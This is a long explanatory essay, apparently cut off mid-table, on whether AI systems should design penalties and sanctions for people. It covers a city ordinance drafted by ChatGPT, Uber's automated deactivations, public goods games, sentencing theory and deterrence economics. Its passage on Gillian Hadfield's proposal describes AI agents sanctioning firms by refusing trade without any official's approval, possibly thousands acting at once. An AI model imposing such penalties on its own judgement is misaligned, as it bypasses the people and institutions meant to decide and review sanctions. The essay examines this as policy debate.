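# Should AI systems be permitted to design punishments and sanctions for people?

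## What it means for an AI system to design a sanction

Designing a sanction means deciding which conduct to penalise, what kind of penalty to use, how large to make it and how steeply to raise it for repeat offences. Legislatures, agencies, employers and online platforms all do this. Some now get help from large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that can answer questions and carry out written tasks. Simpler software has flagged and suspended people for years.

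Suppose a benefits office requires claimants to report any change in income within ten days. Many report late, and the office overpays them in the meantime. A manager asks an AI system for a penalty schedule, which it produces within seconds: a written warning for the first late report, a 5% cut in one month's payment for the second, a 20% cut for the third, and suspension of the claim for the fourth. Should an AI system do this job at all? If so, someone must settle what it may decide, who must approve the result, and what a claimant can demand before a cut takes effect.

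### Five tasks

"The AI punishes people" could describe at least five different jobs. In the benefits office they look like this:

- Writing the rule: income changes must reach the office within ten days.
- Detecting a breach: this claimant's report came on day 19.
- Choosing the penalty for one person: this claimant loses 5% of the March payment.
- Setting the general schedule: warning, 5%, 20%, suspension, for everyone.
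- Carrying the penalty out: the payment system sends the smaller sum.

Software can do any one of these five tasks and leave the other four to people. A speed camera detects speeding, for example, but legislators set the fine. A caseworker who has established that a claimant broke a rule can ask a chatbot what the claimant should lose. A payroll program that deducts the amount a supervisor entered carries out a sanction but doesn't choose it.

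AI systems already write rules. In December 2025 the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of some 20,000 people, gave ChatGPT another county's data center regulations and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. According to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), a news investigation that drew on the manager's chat history, ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute, and the city council passed the ordinance 3-0 less than three months later. ChatGPT had written most of it, including the standards for water and noise. US federal agencies are also experimenting with AI in rulemaking. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports a warning from former officials that courts may overturn the resulting rules.

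A general schedule of penalties can be as short as a formula. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives one for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither does. The penalty depends on a player's history of betrayals, and older betrayals can count for less over time, so that an early mistake eventually stops counting. This is a version of what the political economist Elinor Ostrom called graduated sanctions, penalties that start small and rise with repeated or more serious violations. Such a formula sets the penalty for everyone in advance, without detecting betrayals or naming individuals.

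Strictly, design covers the rule and the schedule. Choosing one person's penalty also counts as design when no schedule exists, because whoever chooses it has to make up the scale. Detection and execution are not design, but they change a design's effects. A 20% cut is a much harsher policy if the detector wrongly flags one claimant in ten. A wrong number in the schedule hurts everyone who reaches that step, while a wrong penalty in a single case hurts one claimant. A reviewer can compare the single case with similar ones, but comparing cases will not expose an error in the schedule because the office treats them all alike.

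### Proposal, default, automatic decision

Systems that do the same task can differ in how much they decide. A proposal has no effect until a person adopts it. A default takes effect unless somebody objects in time. An automatic decision takes effect without anyone exercising real judgement over it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines an automatic decision as one about a person "taken by technical means without meaningful human involvement". The EU's data protection law restricts such decisions.

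Uber's treatment of its drivers is a recent example. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer reviews, and permanently deactivated them if the low reviews persisted. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in October 2026. Uber has stopped the practice and has appealed the fine.

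One system can have different degrees of autonomy for different tasks. The benefits office could let it detect violations automatically, send each penalty letter on Friday unless a caseworker stops it, and propose a penalty schedule for the manager to accept or rewrite.

In practice the degrees are hard to separate, as Kingsland shows. Every text ChatGPT wrote for the council was formally a proposal. Yet the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) reports that ChatGPT produced an anti-discrimination policy from a single prompt, and that the policy passed four days later with only the contact details changed. The city manager says that every ordinance gets human review and that the city uses a text as written when it needs no editing. That principle is fair, but Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*,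 reports that the city's water superintendent did not recognise one of ChatGPT's water fees and called another a mistake. The council later rescinded the data center law. Errors in numbers are probably the easiest for a reader to miss, because a wrong figure reads as smoothly as a right one, and a penalty schedule is mostly numbers.

### Sanctions, punishments and their neighbours

A sanction is a burden or loss that somebody imposes on a person because they judge that the person has broken a rule or norm. It is still a sanction if that judgement is wrong, as when an office loses a report that a claimant made on time and penalises the claimant for not reporting. Such a claimant is a false positive, someone whom the process flags or penalises although they did not break the rule.

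A punishment, as the term is used here, is a sanction that also expresses blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* describes criminal punishment as intentionally burdensome and as conveying society's condemnation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* includes prison, monetary sanctions and community service among the burdens. Philosophers disagree about what punishment is for and, in borderline cases, about how to define it. A 5% cut to a claimant's payment is a punishment if it comes with a letter saying that they failed in their duty, but it may be only a sanction if it appears as an unexplained line on a payment slip.

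Several other things cost people money without being punishments or sanctions, and the hardest to distinguish is a price. The legal scholar Robert Cooter drew the distinction in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). As the website Living Economics summarizes it, a sanction is imposed for doing what is forbidden, whereas a price is charged for doing what is permitted. Most people treat a parking fine as the cost of a convenience and a drunk-driving fine as a response to something nobody should do, although both acts are illegal and both end in a payment. De Geest (2014), in *Irredeemable Acts Rent Seeking and the Limits of the Legal System*, explains when a price makes sense. Pollution is worth allowing when the activity that causes it does more good than the pollution does harm, and the same is true of some speeding. In such cases, it is enough to charge people for the harm they cause and leave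 the choice to them.

Suppose a late report costs the benefits office $15 in staff time, and the office charges the claimant that amount. If the office is content to receive the report late as long as the claimant pays, the charge is a price, and a claimant who pays it every month has done nothing wrong. If the office wants reports on time, the same $15 is a sanction, and that claimant is a repeat offender. A manager who asks an AI system for "a penalty" without saying which is meant leaves the system to decide whether claimants are allowed to report late, as well as how much to charge them.

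A tax differs from a sanction because it falls on lawful income or activity and implies no breach. Compensation is based on the injured party's loss and aims to restore it. If an office recovers $200 it overpaid, that is compensation, and only a charge on top of the $200 is a sanction. Withholding a reward leaves a person without something extra that they had no claim to, but what counts as extra depends on the baseline. An employer who has paid a "discretionary" bonus every December for ten years and withholds it from the one worker who broke a rule is imposing a loss, whatever the contract calls it.

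Three cases put these definitions under some strain.

A benefit cut can be almost any of the above. The office may pay less because the claimant's income rose, in which case it is applying the benefit formula. It may also pay less to recover an overpayment, which is compensation, or because a report was late, which is a sanction. The claimant sees the same smaller payment in each case, so unless the office gives its reason, it is impossible to know whether the cut was a sanction.

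An account suspension can be described as a precaution rather than a sanction. A platform that freezes a driver's account while it checks for fraud can say that it is limiting losses and accusing nobody. That is believable for a day or two, but less so as the check continues, or if the driver turns out to be innocent and never gets the lost earnings back. Permanent deactivation for low reviews is a sanction if the company holds drivers to a standard of service and removes those who fall below it, though the company might call it quality control.

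Reduced visibility of posts is the hardest case to classify. A platform that ranks a post low because few people would want to read it has withheld a reward, since nobody is owed an audience. If it ranks the post low because it judges that the author broke a content rule, it has imposed a sanction, possibly without the author ever finding out. A secret demotion can hardly be a punishment, because it expresses blame to no one. But the secrecy does not make it milder, since the author can neither contest nor learn from a penalty they do not know about.

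### The public goods game

Much of the experimental evidence on sanctions comes from one small model of cooperation. In a public goods game each player keeps tokens or puts them into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, ran a standard version with 182 men at a German university. Four players get 20 tokens each. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it four ways, so each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, including the one who put it there. A player who contributes *c* tokens ends with

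20 − *c* + 0.4 × (all tokens in the pot).

*When Transparency Backfires* (2026) gives the general form of the game, in which *n* players share a pot that is multiplied by *r*. The dilemma exists whenever *r* is between 1 and *n*. Here each contributed token returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to its owner, so each player does best by keeping their tokens while the others contribute. A player who does this is a free rider, someone who benefits from a shared effort without contributing to it.

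| What happens | Player A | The other three | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | 32 each | 128 |
| A keeps 20, the others contribute | 44 | 24 each | 116 |
| The same, then one contributor spends 4 tokens to punish A | 32 | 20, 24 and 24 | 100 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 each | 80 |

The third row adds costly punishment, which means paying out of one's own earnings to reduce another player's. After each round, the players see what everyone contributed and can spend tokens to punish one another. Each token spent removes three, so four tokens take 12 from A, the free rider, and reduce A's earnings from 44 to 32, which is what A would have had by contributing. The experimenter chooses the rate. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (Weber, Weisel and Gächter, 2018) compared this rate with one-for-one, at which the same deduction would cost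 12 tokens.

A deduction of 12 tokens cancels what A gained by free riding but still leaves A well ahead of the three people who contributed. Bringing A down to the 24 that a contributor held before anyone spent on punishment would take a deduction of 20. So even in a game with perfect records and a single kind of offence, there are two defensible penalties, and arithmetic alone can't determine which is right. The deduction of 12 also shrinks the group's total by 16 tokens in that round, which is a waste unless it raises contributions later.

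Economists call any deduction aimed at another player "punishment", whether or not it carries blame. The five tasks are also divided unusually in the game. The computer handles detection and execution without error, the players choose the penalties, and no written rule sets how much anyone should contribute. In the variant that *When Transparency Backfires* describes, one member becomes a leader who alone can sanction the others. The leader can take no more than a member's balance, and nobody can deduct anything from the leader. An AI system could be the leader, and it would have no earnings of its own at stake.

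### Who counts as uncooperative

Pfattheicher and Keller, like much of the literature, call people who contribute too little "uncooperative". The word goes beyond what anyone observed, which is only a low contribution. To test what lies behind low contributions, Weber and colleagues first measured how much each participant would give depending on what the others gave. In their first study, 48.9% were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and 26.6% were free riders, who give nothing regardless of what others give. The rest fitted neither type.

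Some of these people then played a single round without punishment. About 21 of the 27 free riders (78%) contributed nothing, as did about 10 of the 41 conditional cooperators (24%). So roughly a third of the classified players who gave nothing were willing to cooperate. One likely reason, according to Weber and colleagues, is that someone who would gladly match the others but expects little of them behaves just like a free rider. Neither a human observer nor a program can tell the two apart from a list of contributions.

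The low contributor may also be a dissenter. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* tests theoretical models in which punishment can sustain any group norm, good or bad, using a game in which contributing is inefficient for the group. A player who holds back in that game is acting sensibly but still appears in the record as having failed to contribute.

In the benefits office, four claimants have each reported on day 19. One hid a new job to keep the extra money. Another thinks the office has no right to the information and wrote to say so. A third misread the deadline, and the last was in hospital. Only the claimant who hid the job is a free rider, but the AI system's schedule gives all four the same warning and, next time, the same 5% cut. A fading record like the one in *From Firms to Computation* would help the claimant who misread a date once. But because past breaches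 fade with time whatever the reason for them, it would also clear the record of the claimant who hid the job, and it would keep penalising someone whose illness recurs. Telling these cases apart requires information that the reporting dates don't contain and that mostly only the claimants have.

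## Moral arguments for and against machine-designed punishment

Philosophers who write about AI and punishment mostly have in mind a criminal court choosing a sentence for a convicted offender. Drafting a benefits office's penalty schedule is a different task, and only some of their arguments apply to a system that does it. Much also depends on who makes the final decision, since an objection to a machine that imposes punishments may have no force against one whose proposals an official can reject.

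Most premises in these arguments come from two families of theory. Consequentialists justify punishment by its good effects, chiefly less crime, while retributivists justify it as what a wrongdoer deserves. Retributivists infer from desert that a penalty must be proportionate, meaning no heavier than the seriousness of the wrong warrants. Negative retributivists accept only this upper limit and justify punishment on other grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's advice to separate the questions of why to have punishment at all, whom to punish, and how much. It also describes a mixed theory in which the legislature sets sentencing ranges to reduce crime and judges choose within them according to desert. An AI system could be fit to set the ranges but unfit to choose sentences within them, or the reverse.

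### Like cases alike

The argument from consistency has three premises:

- Human punishers are biased and erratic.
- Justice requires them to treat like cases alike.
- A well-made system would do this better than they do.

There is good evidence that people punish inconsistently. *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* (Ryberg, 2023) cites a four-year Nebraska study in which one judge gave drug offenders prison terms twice as long as a colleague gave in similar cases. An objector can answer that the cases only looked similar because the records left out differences the judges saw. Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, describes sentencing as an individualised analysis of the offender, the offence and the public interest. Such analysis matters in cases like those of the benefits office's four claimants, who all reported on day 19 but for different reasons.

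In *Iudicium ex Machinae*, Thomsen (2020) replies that every case has countless features, such as the temperature in Marrakesh at the time of the offence, but only a few bear on the just sentence. A theory of sentencing identifies those few, and a human judge can tell the system whether they are present. The reply is fair, but it moves the judgement to the person who enters the data. If one caseworker counts a misread deadline as a mitigating circumstance and another doesn't, two claimants with identical cases will still lose different amounts, and the system's exact arithmetic will make the difference harder to see. Thomsen accepts that much human discretion would remain, including the prosecutor's choice of charge.

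The requirement to treat like cases alike is less safe than it looks. Ryberg examines a proposal by the legal theorist Vincent Chiao in which judges record the relevant facts and the sentence in each of their cases. An algorithm learns from these records and shows a judge the usual sentence for similar cases. The judge may depart from it, and the new sentence goes into the data. Over time, sentences should cluster more tightly around the average.

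But the average sentence may be wrong. Suppose the just sentence for some crime is 6 months, and three judges give 8, 12 and 16. With the algorithm's help they give 11, 12 and 13. The harshest sentence is three months shorter and the most lenient three months longer, but offenders still serve 6 months too many on average. Ryberg doubts that this is an improvement, and points out that retributivists generally think current sentences are too long. Andreas von Hirsch, a leading theorist of proportionality, held that prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes.

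A defender of the algorithm may argue that equal treatment has value in itself, whatever the level of punishment. Theorists call this ordinal or relative proportionality, which requires equally severe punishments for equally serious crimes and heavier ones for worse crimes. By itself it would permit 25 years for petty theft as long as burglars got more, so a theory also needs absolute proportionality, the right amount of punishment for each crime. Ryberg finds no good way to combine the two. If equality always comes first, a court that wrongly gave one thief 20 years must give the next thief 20 years as well. But any amount of disparity would be justified by a tiny improvement in the average sentence if the right amount always comes first. The two could be weighed against each other, but Ryberg knows of nobody who has specified how much weight each should get.

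Ryberg may concede too little here. The scattered and the uniform sentences are equally bad only if each undeserved month is as bad as the one before. If the tenth is worse than the first, the uniform sentences are better. For example, squaring each offender's excess gives a total of 140 for the scattered sentences and 110 for the uniform ones. Ryberg says that no one has defended such a view, but Thomsen attributes it to many theories of just sentencing. Either way, the view is natural, since most people would rather see ten offenders serve a month too long than one offender serve ten months too long. So consistency probably has some value even when the general level of sentences is wrong, though it doesn't correct that level. American reformers met the same problem long before AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Punishment* (2018), policy analysts turned to fixed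 prison terms for fairness, but fixed terms were fair only if offenders deserved them, and the doctrine of "just deserts" in sentencing grew out of that difficulty.

Whether a system can do better than people depends on its design. Thomsen rejects training a system on past sentences. Someone who trains a model to forecast rain can check whether it rained, but nobody can look up whether a past sentence was just, and courts may have over-punished so regularly that the data contain few just sentences to learn from. Thomsen would instead have programmers write a theory of just sentencing into the software. Since philosophers disagree about which theory is right, the software would weight each theory's recommended sentence by the probability that the theory is true. Three theories with probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%, which recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison, would yield a sentence of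 about 101 days.

None of the three theories recommends 101 days, and under the most probable one that sentence is more than three times too long. Thomsen presents the calculation as a simplification, and a version that treated excess as worse than leniency would probably produce a lower figure. More fundamentally, *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing* claims that retributivists have not yet developed the framework they would need to determine how severe a punishment should be. If so, the programmers have nothing definite to encode. An LLM that drafts a penalty schedule follows neither plan. Usually nobody has given it a theory of just penalties, but its training data describes a great many existing ones, so the penalties it proposes may well be similarly severe.

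The argument from consistency gives little support for letting AI systems design sanctions. Once the office has a written schedule, all claimants on the same step lose the same percentage, whether a manager or an AI system wrote it. Consistency is a reason to have a schedule, and perhaps to let software apply it. An AI designer could also make the rules more consistent with each other, for example by flagging that the office cuts 20% for a late form and 5% for a concealed job. This is useful, and the system can do it by making a proposal to an official.

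### Formulas and commissions

Most people agree that today's AI systems are not moral agents. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whose argument the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, attributes this to their lack of sentience, since they feel neither pleasure nor pain. A defender of AI drafting can accept this but deny that it matters. Legislatures already set penalties with the help of formulas and tables, which are not moral agents either, and nobody thinks this makes the penalties invalid. On this view, an AI draft is the same kind of aid, so legislatures may use it too.

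Machine-designed punishment has precedents. Thomsen counts sentencing guidelines as algorithms because they use a set procedure to turn the facts of a case into a recommended sentence. An expert commission wrote the US federal guidelines. *Machine Learning's Role In Sentencing* mentions that these were once mandatory, so for years judges had to work largely within a table. But the comparison with an LLM is flawed. Guidelines apply a judgement that people have already made, and legislators can summon the commission's members and ask why they chose a number. An LLM produces the number itself, and there may be no one who ever had a reason for it.

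Still, a law doesn't get its authority from whoever drafted it. A town may copy a neighbouring county's fines although the county's legislators have no power over the town. The town can also telephone the county to ask why the fine is $500 and what happened after it was introduced. Kingsland could not do that with ChatGPT's water fees. So the argument shows that something without moral agency may draft penalties, provided that the people who adopt the draft find reasons for its numbers. It does not support a schedule of penalties that takes effect by itself, because in all these precedents, and with automatic speeding fines too, somebody with authority adopted the formula.

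*Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests* (Bracanović, 2026) offers a bolder defence based on Peter Singer's preference utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act best satisfies everyone's preferences, counted equally. Bracanović suspects that much of the resistance to sentencing algorithms rests on an unfounded belief in human superiority. That may be right, but the quality of a decision cannot be all that counts, because your neighbour may not fine you for speeding even if their judgement is excellent.

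Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, wants AI systems to take part in enforcement as well. In Hadfield's theory, social order depends on ordinary people being willing to penalise what a shared authority, such as a court or a village meeting, has classed as wrong. They do this by criticising or shunning offenders, or by taking their business elsewhere. If AI agents do much of the world's buying and hiring and never penalise anyone, people will have less reason to follow the rules. Hadfield therefore argues that agents should learn to predict how a community's institutions would class an act, and should help penalise wrongdoing, for instance by refusing to trade with a firm that flouts the law.

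Hadfield's view supports only limited machine design, since it leaves the people to decide what counts as wrong. But it allows machines more discretion in individual cases than most views do, because an agent that drops a supplier has imposed a sanction without any official's approval. In one of Hadfield's examples, many people on social media accuse a long-standing supplier of not paying its taxes, and the agent must decide whether to keep buying. If a human buyer overreacts, the supplier loses one customer. The danger with agents is that thousands running on the same model might all leave in the same week.

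### Can a machine blame?

The best-known argument against machine punishment goes back to the philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1965 article on the expressive function of punishment. Feinberg held that blame separates a punishment from a mere penalty such as a parking ticket. Reeves's *What Punishment Expresses* quotes Feinberg's admission that it is harder to say exactly what a punishment expresses.

Later theorists have tried to fill this in. *Recognising state blame in sentencing* explains that, for von Hirsch, censure treats offenders as people capable of moral deliberation and gives them an opportunity to respond, but does not aim to provoke a response. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Antony Duff's more demanding view, that punishment is a kind of secular penance. For Duff, it should persuade offenders to recognise and repent the wrong, and its burden serves as an apology to those they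 wronged.

If punishment must express a community's blame, as the expressive theory holds, then a machine that cannot blame cannot punish. Critics of the theory object that a conviction or formal denunciation already condemns the offender, so prison or a fine isn't needed to express blame. If the added burden has some other purpose, such as deterrence, its size needn't express anything and a machine could calculate it. Duff replies that the burden is part of the message, because it keeps the offender's attention on the wrong and gives the offender's apology some weight. Brooks (2025), in *A Critique of Von Hirsch's Censure Theory*, identifies three problems with von Hirsch's version of the expressive theory and argues that some of them have no solution.

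The claim that machines cannot blame is easier to accept, but it is unclear how much blaming a punisher must do. Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine* stresses that human judges can show empathy and speak to an offender as one moral agent to another, which AI judges may never be able to do. Yet a magistrate who reads out the fortieth shoplifting fine of the day may feel nothing, and the court as an institution still condemns the offender through that fine.

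An AI system could draft a penalty for an official to impose, so it would not have to deliver the punishment's message. Similarly, a president who apologises for a massacre in a speechwriter's words has apologised, as long as the president means them.

On most expressive theories, the severity of a punishment shows how seriously the community takes the wrong, so an official who imposes a penalty also expresses a judgement through its size. A schedule that deducts 5% for a second late report and 20% for a third is therefore a list of moral judgements. An official who adopts it has to hold those judgements or act for somebody who does. Judges who dislike a mandatory sentence can still pronounce it because they speak for the legislature, which made the judgement. If an LLM chose 20% and no one ever considered whether a third late report is that serious, nobody has made the judgement that the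 official is supposed to express.

The argument therefore applies to sanction design only where the sanctions are punishments. If the office charges for lateness as a library does, the charge expresses no blame, so there is no message that a machine could undermine. But a claimant who loses a fifth of a month's income will probably feel blamed whatever the letter calls it, which officials should consider if they are tempted to avoid the argument by treating sanctions as charges.

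### Standing

Blame also requires standing, a position from which one may hold another person to account. A stranger on a bus who overhears that you never visit your mother lacks the standing to tell you off for it. If only those with standing may punish, an AI system may not punish anyone, because it holds no public office and is not a fellow citizen.

Only the one who imposes a penalty needs standing to punish, so an official who has standing can adopt a proposal from a source that has none. A judge, for example, may use a draft written by a law clerk, who has no standing to sentence anybody. The objection that AI lacks standing therefore fails against AI drafting. It does exclude a system that punishes people on its own behalf, which would include some of the AI agents in Hadfield's scheme if they meant their refusals as blame.

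Officials can lack standing too. Duus-Otterström and Kelly (2019), in *Injustice and the right to punish*, argue that injustice can undermine a state's standing to blame offenders. A state without political legitimacy may then punish only crimes that are morally wrong whatever the law says, such as assault, and only after legal procedures that meet minimal standards. Reporting a change of income on day 19, by contrast, is wrong, if at all, only because the benefits office set a ten-day limit. Many rules that an AI system might help to enforce are like this, and an authority that has treated people unjustly has the weakest case for punishing those who break them. A benefits office that loses letters and pays late is poorly placed to blame claimants for missing deadlines, and an AI system given only the claimants' records will not take the office's failures into account.

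Companies sometimes justify penalties by citing the user's agreement to the terms of service. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar theory of criminal punishment, that people who knowingly break the law tacitly consent to the consequences. One objection is that this would make any penalty acceptable, however savage, once the authority had announced it. The same objection applies when a driver has accepted a platform's terms. The driver's agreement may allow the company to impose some penalty, but it cannot show that the penalty is proportionate.

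### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose an AI system wrongly cuts a claimant's payment. The programmers didn't foresee it, the manager didn't decide it, and blaming the software is pointless. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody seems to be an appropriate target of blame. The argument from this gap is that nobody may impose penalties unless someone will answer for the mistakes, and that no one will answer for the mistakes an AI system makes.

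One reply is that we can usually find someone to hold responsible. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, fined Uber for its automatic deactivations. But a fine on a company doesn't establish that any particular person was at fault. It helps to ask first, as Gogoshin does in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, what moral responsibility is good for. If the claimant mainly needs the money back, an explanation and a correction to the system, the law can require all of these from the office without finding a culprit. The responsibility gap is harder to close if the claimant also needs someone to feel sorry.

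Another reply is to blame the machine anyway. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) quotes the view that blame without a responsible subject is "merely shouting into the void", but suggests that such blame may still do victims of AI harm some good. That may be true, but blaming the machine does not restore anyone's payment, and an office that encouraged it would be excusing itself too easily.

The responsibility gap is widest where a system makes thousands of individual decisions a day and no person sees any of them. It should be easier to close for sanction design. A schedule of sanctions is a page long and rarely changes, so a named official can study it for a month before signing. That official can fairly be held responsible for the schedule if they had the time, knowledge and power to refuse it, but an official who lacked these would be taking blame without being responsible.

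### Reasons

An authority that penalises people owes them reasons they can contest, partly out of respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Hegel's complaint that deterrence treats a man "like a dog", because a threat gives him nothing to think about except the punishment. People who know the reason for a penalty can also point out when it is mistaken. If AI systems cannot give such reasons, they should not set penalties.

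Thomsen disputes that AI is less transparent than people. Thomsen counts an algorithm as transparent to people who can reliably predict its output for any input. A published, hand-written sentencing program of moderate complexity would meet that standard. Human judges are less transparent, because no one can observe how they decide and the reasons people give for their decisions are often inaccurate. The comparison with judges is reasonable, but it favours a kind of software that offices are not buying. Nobody can predict an LLM's answers from its inner workings, so the transparency objection applies fully when a caseworker asks one what a particular claimant should lose.

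An AI-written schedule easily passes Thomsen's test, because any claimant can read that a second late report carries a 5% penalty. But the schedule doesn't explain why the penalty is 5% rather than 2%, and the test doesn't require it to. Officials who adopt the schedule can still supply a reason, and a good reason for 5% is equally good whoever thought of the number. The danger is that they will invent a reason to fit a number they already have. Legislators do this too, so it is not a special objection to AI. One check is whether officials would lower the figure if a claimant showed that their reason was bad.

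If a system always named exactly the penalty a person deserves, but no one could find out how, a retributivist who cares only about outcomes would have no objection. On Duff's view the system would fail, because an offender who cannot see why the penalty fits the crime cannot accept it as deserved, and a penalty that cannot be accepted in this way is only hard treatment.

The example also assumes that the system is accurate, which somebody would have to establish in practice. *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence* starts from a similar case, an algorithm that seems very good at sentencing, and considers how to compare it with human judges. Chiao would measure AI against existing practice. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* objects that we cannot call a change an improvement without knowing the ideal it should approach. People who knew the ideal well enough to certify the system could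 usually give the offender at least part of it as a reason. If they don't know it, they have no grounds for calling the system accurate. An unexplained penalty that everyone knows to be correct is therefore likely to be rare, except on questions of plain fact, such as the date a form arrived.

### Authorisation

Penalties bind people who never individually agreed to them. Democratic theorists conclude that penalties must be authorised through a process in which those people have a say. Nobody elects an AI system, so its penalties seem to lack authority.

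AI-designed sanctions lack democratic legitimacy if they take effect without public deliberation. But if a council publishes an AI-written schedule of sanctions, discloses which system wrote it, hears claimants' objections for two months, changes three of the numbers and passes the result in open session, the schedule seems legitimate. The system had no mandate, but neither would a lawyer hired to draft the schedule. By contrast, Kingsland spent only four days on its anti-discrimination policy, which left little time for debate.

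Even when others vote on the penalties, the drafter chooses where discussion starts. Councillors who receive a schedule of 5%, 20% and suspension will argue about whether 20% should be 15%, but may never ask whether a late form should be penalised at all. Human drafters have the same power, and the remedy in both cases is to ask for several drafts, including one with no penalties, which is easy with an AI system. Legitimacy, people's belief that an authority is entitled to decide and ought to be obeyed, also matters in practice. Tiarks, in *The impact of algorithms on legitimacy in sentencing*, notes that regulation is harder and more costly where authorities lack it.

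The more serious objection is that people may authorise a terrible sentencing system. Thomsen, who defends automated sentencing in principle, thinks this is the best reason not to try it. In some countries sentences have grown more severe for decades, partly because of penal populism, in which politicians appeal to uninformed punitive attitudes among the public. Judges have used their discretion to soften the effect. An automated system built in such a climate would apply the harsher sentences without a judge to moderate them.

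This objection applies directly to sanction design, and open debate does not remove it, because the populism arises in that debate. It also applies to penalties designed without AI, since legislators can write a savage schedule themselves. I think most negative retributivists would conclude that a vote is necessary but not sufficient for a just penalty. Proportionality limits what a majority may choose, and someone who deals with individual cases needs the power to impose less than the schedule prescribes.

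### The official who signs everything

Several of these objections are much weaker once an accountable official adopts the machine's proposal, so it matters what adopting involves. Two benefits offices could use the same AI-written schedule and cut claimants' payments by the same amounts, but adopt it in different ways. In one, the manager has worked through every step, asked how a 20% cut would affect a family's ability to pay rent, and can defend the figure. In the other, the manager signs whatever the system proposes and would have signed a 60% cut just as readily.

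A consequentialist will see no difference between the two offices until the system proposes something foolish. Under the other arguments, they differ from the start. In the second office no one has judged that a third late report is serious enough to cost a fifth of a month's income, so if the cut is meant as a punishment, it expresses a judgement that nobody holds. The manager can't give a claimant a reason for it. The public gave the manager the power to set penalties, and the manager has quietly passed it to the system. Only the responsibility gap seems to close, because the manager signed the decision. But the manager is answerable for carelessness, and knowing this doesn't help a claimant contest the 20% cut.

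The case is harder if a more careful manager compares the system's proposals with their own decisions for a year, concludes that the system does better, and from then on signs everything. This manager has reasons to rely on the system, as a doctor has reasons to rely on a laboratory. That seems good enough for questions of fact and for applying a schedule that people have already settled. It is much weaker for severity, because the manager needs a standard by which the system did better. If the standard was the manager's own decisions, the system could at best have matched them. If it was something else, such as a view about what late reporting deserves, the manager can already use it to judge each step of the schedule, and four steps are few enough to do so.

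## What a system that optimises deterrence would choose

Deterrence is the easiest of punishment's possible benefits to quantify, so it is a natural thing to ask an AI system to optimise. A manager might ask for the cheapest schedule of penalties that will stop claimants hiding income. Economists solved this problem in the 1960s, and their solution is much harsher than most people would want.

### Rare detection and heavy penalties

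The standard model comes from a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). In this model, a person commits an offence if they expect to get more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. The expected penalty is the chance of conviction times the size of the penalty. A 25% chance of a $4,000 fine and a 10% chance of a $10,000 fine both have an expected penalty of $1,000. People who care only about the average result, whom economists call risk neutral, respond to both threats in the same way.

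But the second threat costs the authority less. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) use these figures in *Public Enforcement of Law* to explain why. Catching a quarter of offenders takes more inspectors than catching a tenth, while a bigger fine costs the authority almost nothing. The authority can therefore cut inspections and raise the fine without weakening deterrence. It can repeat this until the fine equals everything the offender owns. In Becker's version, if offenders are risk neutral, society loses least when the chance of conviction is "arbitrarily close to zero" and the penalty is large enough to compensate.

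Becker did not think that real offenders were risk neutral. The crime data of the time suggested that they liked risk, and a rare heavy penalty deters such people less than a frequent light one when the expected punishment is the same. Still, as Persson and Siven (2007) note in *The Becker Paradox and Type I versus Type II Errors*, the model makes capital punishment optimal, although real societies rarely use it.

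Later economists found reasons for milder penalties within the model. One is that even a small chance of ruin burdens people who dislike risk. Stigler (1974) gives another in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, the thief may as well take $5,000, so penalties for small offences must be low enough that larger ones can be punished more severely. The benefits office faces this problem when a claimant misses the ten-day deadline. The claimant can still report the income late or hide it. If the penalty is the same for both, hiding it is the better choice, since the office may not find out. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, would charge people who report their own violation slightly less than the expected fine for those who don't. If the office catches 10% of concealers and fines them $10,000, the fine for a late report should be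 just under $1,000.

Becker also mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is very severe. That restraint requires a person who can refuse, so it is absent when the decision is automatic.

### When the detector makes mistakes

So far, only people who break the rule have paid. Suppose instead that the office's detector sometimes flags honest claimants. Let

- *b* be what a claimant gains by breaking the rule,
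- *s* be the penalty,
- *p*₁ be the chance of the penalty for someone who breaks the rule, and
- *p*₀ be the chance of the penalty for someone who obeys it.

A claimant who breaks the rule expects to end up with *b* − *p*₁*s*, and one who obeys expects to lose *p*₀*s*. A self-interested, risk-neutral claimant therefore obeys when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *s* ≥ *b*.

The smallest penalty that deters is *b* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀). The table shows this penalty for claimants who could each gain $1,000 by hiding a job.

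| *p*₁ (guilty) | *p*₀ (innocent) | Smallest penalty that deters | Expected loss of an innocent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | $2,222 | $111 |
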